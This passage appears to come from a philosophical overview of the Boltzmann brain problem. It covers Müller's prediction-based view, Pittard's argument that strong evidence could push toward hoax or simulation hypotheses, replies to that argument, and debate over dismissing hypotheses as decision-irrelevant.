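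In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a more radical answer. Müller argues that there is no fact about whether a person is the human or one of the Boltzmann brains that match her. She can only ask what she will experience next. Müller answers that question with a prediction rule like Solomonoff induction, which makes an ordinary next moment far more probable than a sudden collapse into chaos, however many Boltzmann brains there are. If he is right, cosmologists can't reject a theory for predicting too many Boltzmann brains. McQueen objects that Müller doesn't make clear what a self is, and that the probabilities of moving from one experience to the next are therefore not well defined.

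### A worse worry than being a Boltzmann brain

Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, agrees that nobody should conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain. But he thinks that strong evidence for a universe full of them could create a more serious problem. Suppose the astronomer seems to remember that cosmologists all agree that their best theories predict such a universe. There are three possibilities:

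- The universe really is full of Boltzmann brains with experiences like hers.
- The cosmologists do agree, but they are wrong.
- The cosmologists don't agree, and something has deceived her about what they think, such as a vivid dream or an elaborate hoax.

If she should think herself equally likely to be any observer with her experiences, believing either the first or the third would undermine her trust in everything she has read. She can keep trusting her senses only if the scientists are wrong, which is harder to believe the stronger their evidence seems.

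Pittard compares this to a man who collects a hundred ordinary coins from different places, flips each once in a lonely wood, and sees every one land tails. This is so unlikely that he might reasonably suspect he is dreaming, even though he gave this almost no probability before. Pittard concedes that the present evidence for Boltzmann brains is too weak to have this effect, because cosmology is unsettled and its leading theories could easily be wrong.

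If the evidence ever became that strong, it would change which possibilities she can ignore when she acts. The possibility that she is a brain that dissolves within a second makes close to no difference to most choices. The possibility that she is the victim of a hoax does matter, because she would have a life to lead and her decisions might expose the hoax or harm the people behind it. If she moved her probability from Boltzmann brains to hoaxes and lasting simulations, she would have to start considering that probability again.

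Pittard's argument assumes that a person is equally likely to be any observer with her experiences. The philosophers Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield object that this assumption would, absurdly, prevent her from becoming confident that most brains with her evidence are Boltzmann brains, even if she took it for granted that she was an ordinary, reliable observer. Pittard replies that they treat it as very unlikely from the start that Boltzmann brains are a large majority of the brains with her evidence, and that whether this is unlikely depends on the evidence. For example, suppose ordinary people outnumber Boltzmann brains with orderly experiences by nine to one, and equal shares of both groups remember flipping a hundred coins. For the people, the chance of a hundred tails is 1 in 2^100. If a Boltzmann brain is equally likely to remember any number of tails from 0 to 100, its chance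 of remembering a hundred is 1 in 101. Among those who remember a hundred tails, Boltzmann brains then outnumber people by about 10^27 to one, although people outnumber them overall.

### "It doesn't matter anyway"

People also call a hypothesis irrelevant because they don't want to think about it. One writer on LessWrong claims that anyone who says "even if this is true, it has no implications for my decisions" is rationalising. The writer argues that a hypothesis interesting enough to discuss must bear on something that person cares about, so their best decisions very likely depend on whether it is true.

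This is too strong as a general rule, since the passenger on the runaway train is right that the possibility of fake buttons makes no difference to which one she should press. Some commenters on the post distinguish between saying that a hypothesis doesn't affect one particular decision, which is all the passenger says, and saying that it doesn't matter at all.

Another commenter describes a more telling pattern, in which someone treats a claim as important until evidence against it turns up, then says it never mattered. Suppose a cosmologist presents her theory as a true description of the universe. A colleague points out that it predicts vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, and she answers that nobody needs to worry about this because a Boltzmann brain can't do anything. That would be a good answer to whether he should keep saving for his pension, but it doesn't address his question of whether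 her theory is believable.

People can also easily dismiss an idea before working out its consequences. One commenter thinks most people do this with the simulation hypothesis, by saying that we can't know enough about the simulators to predict what they would do. That may be true, but someone who has never compared a simulation that ends this year with one that lasts a lifetime can't yet know whether the hypothesis should change how she saves for retirement.
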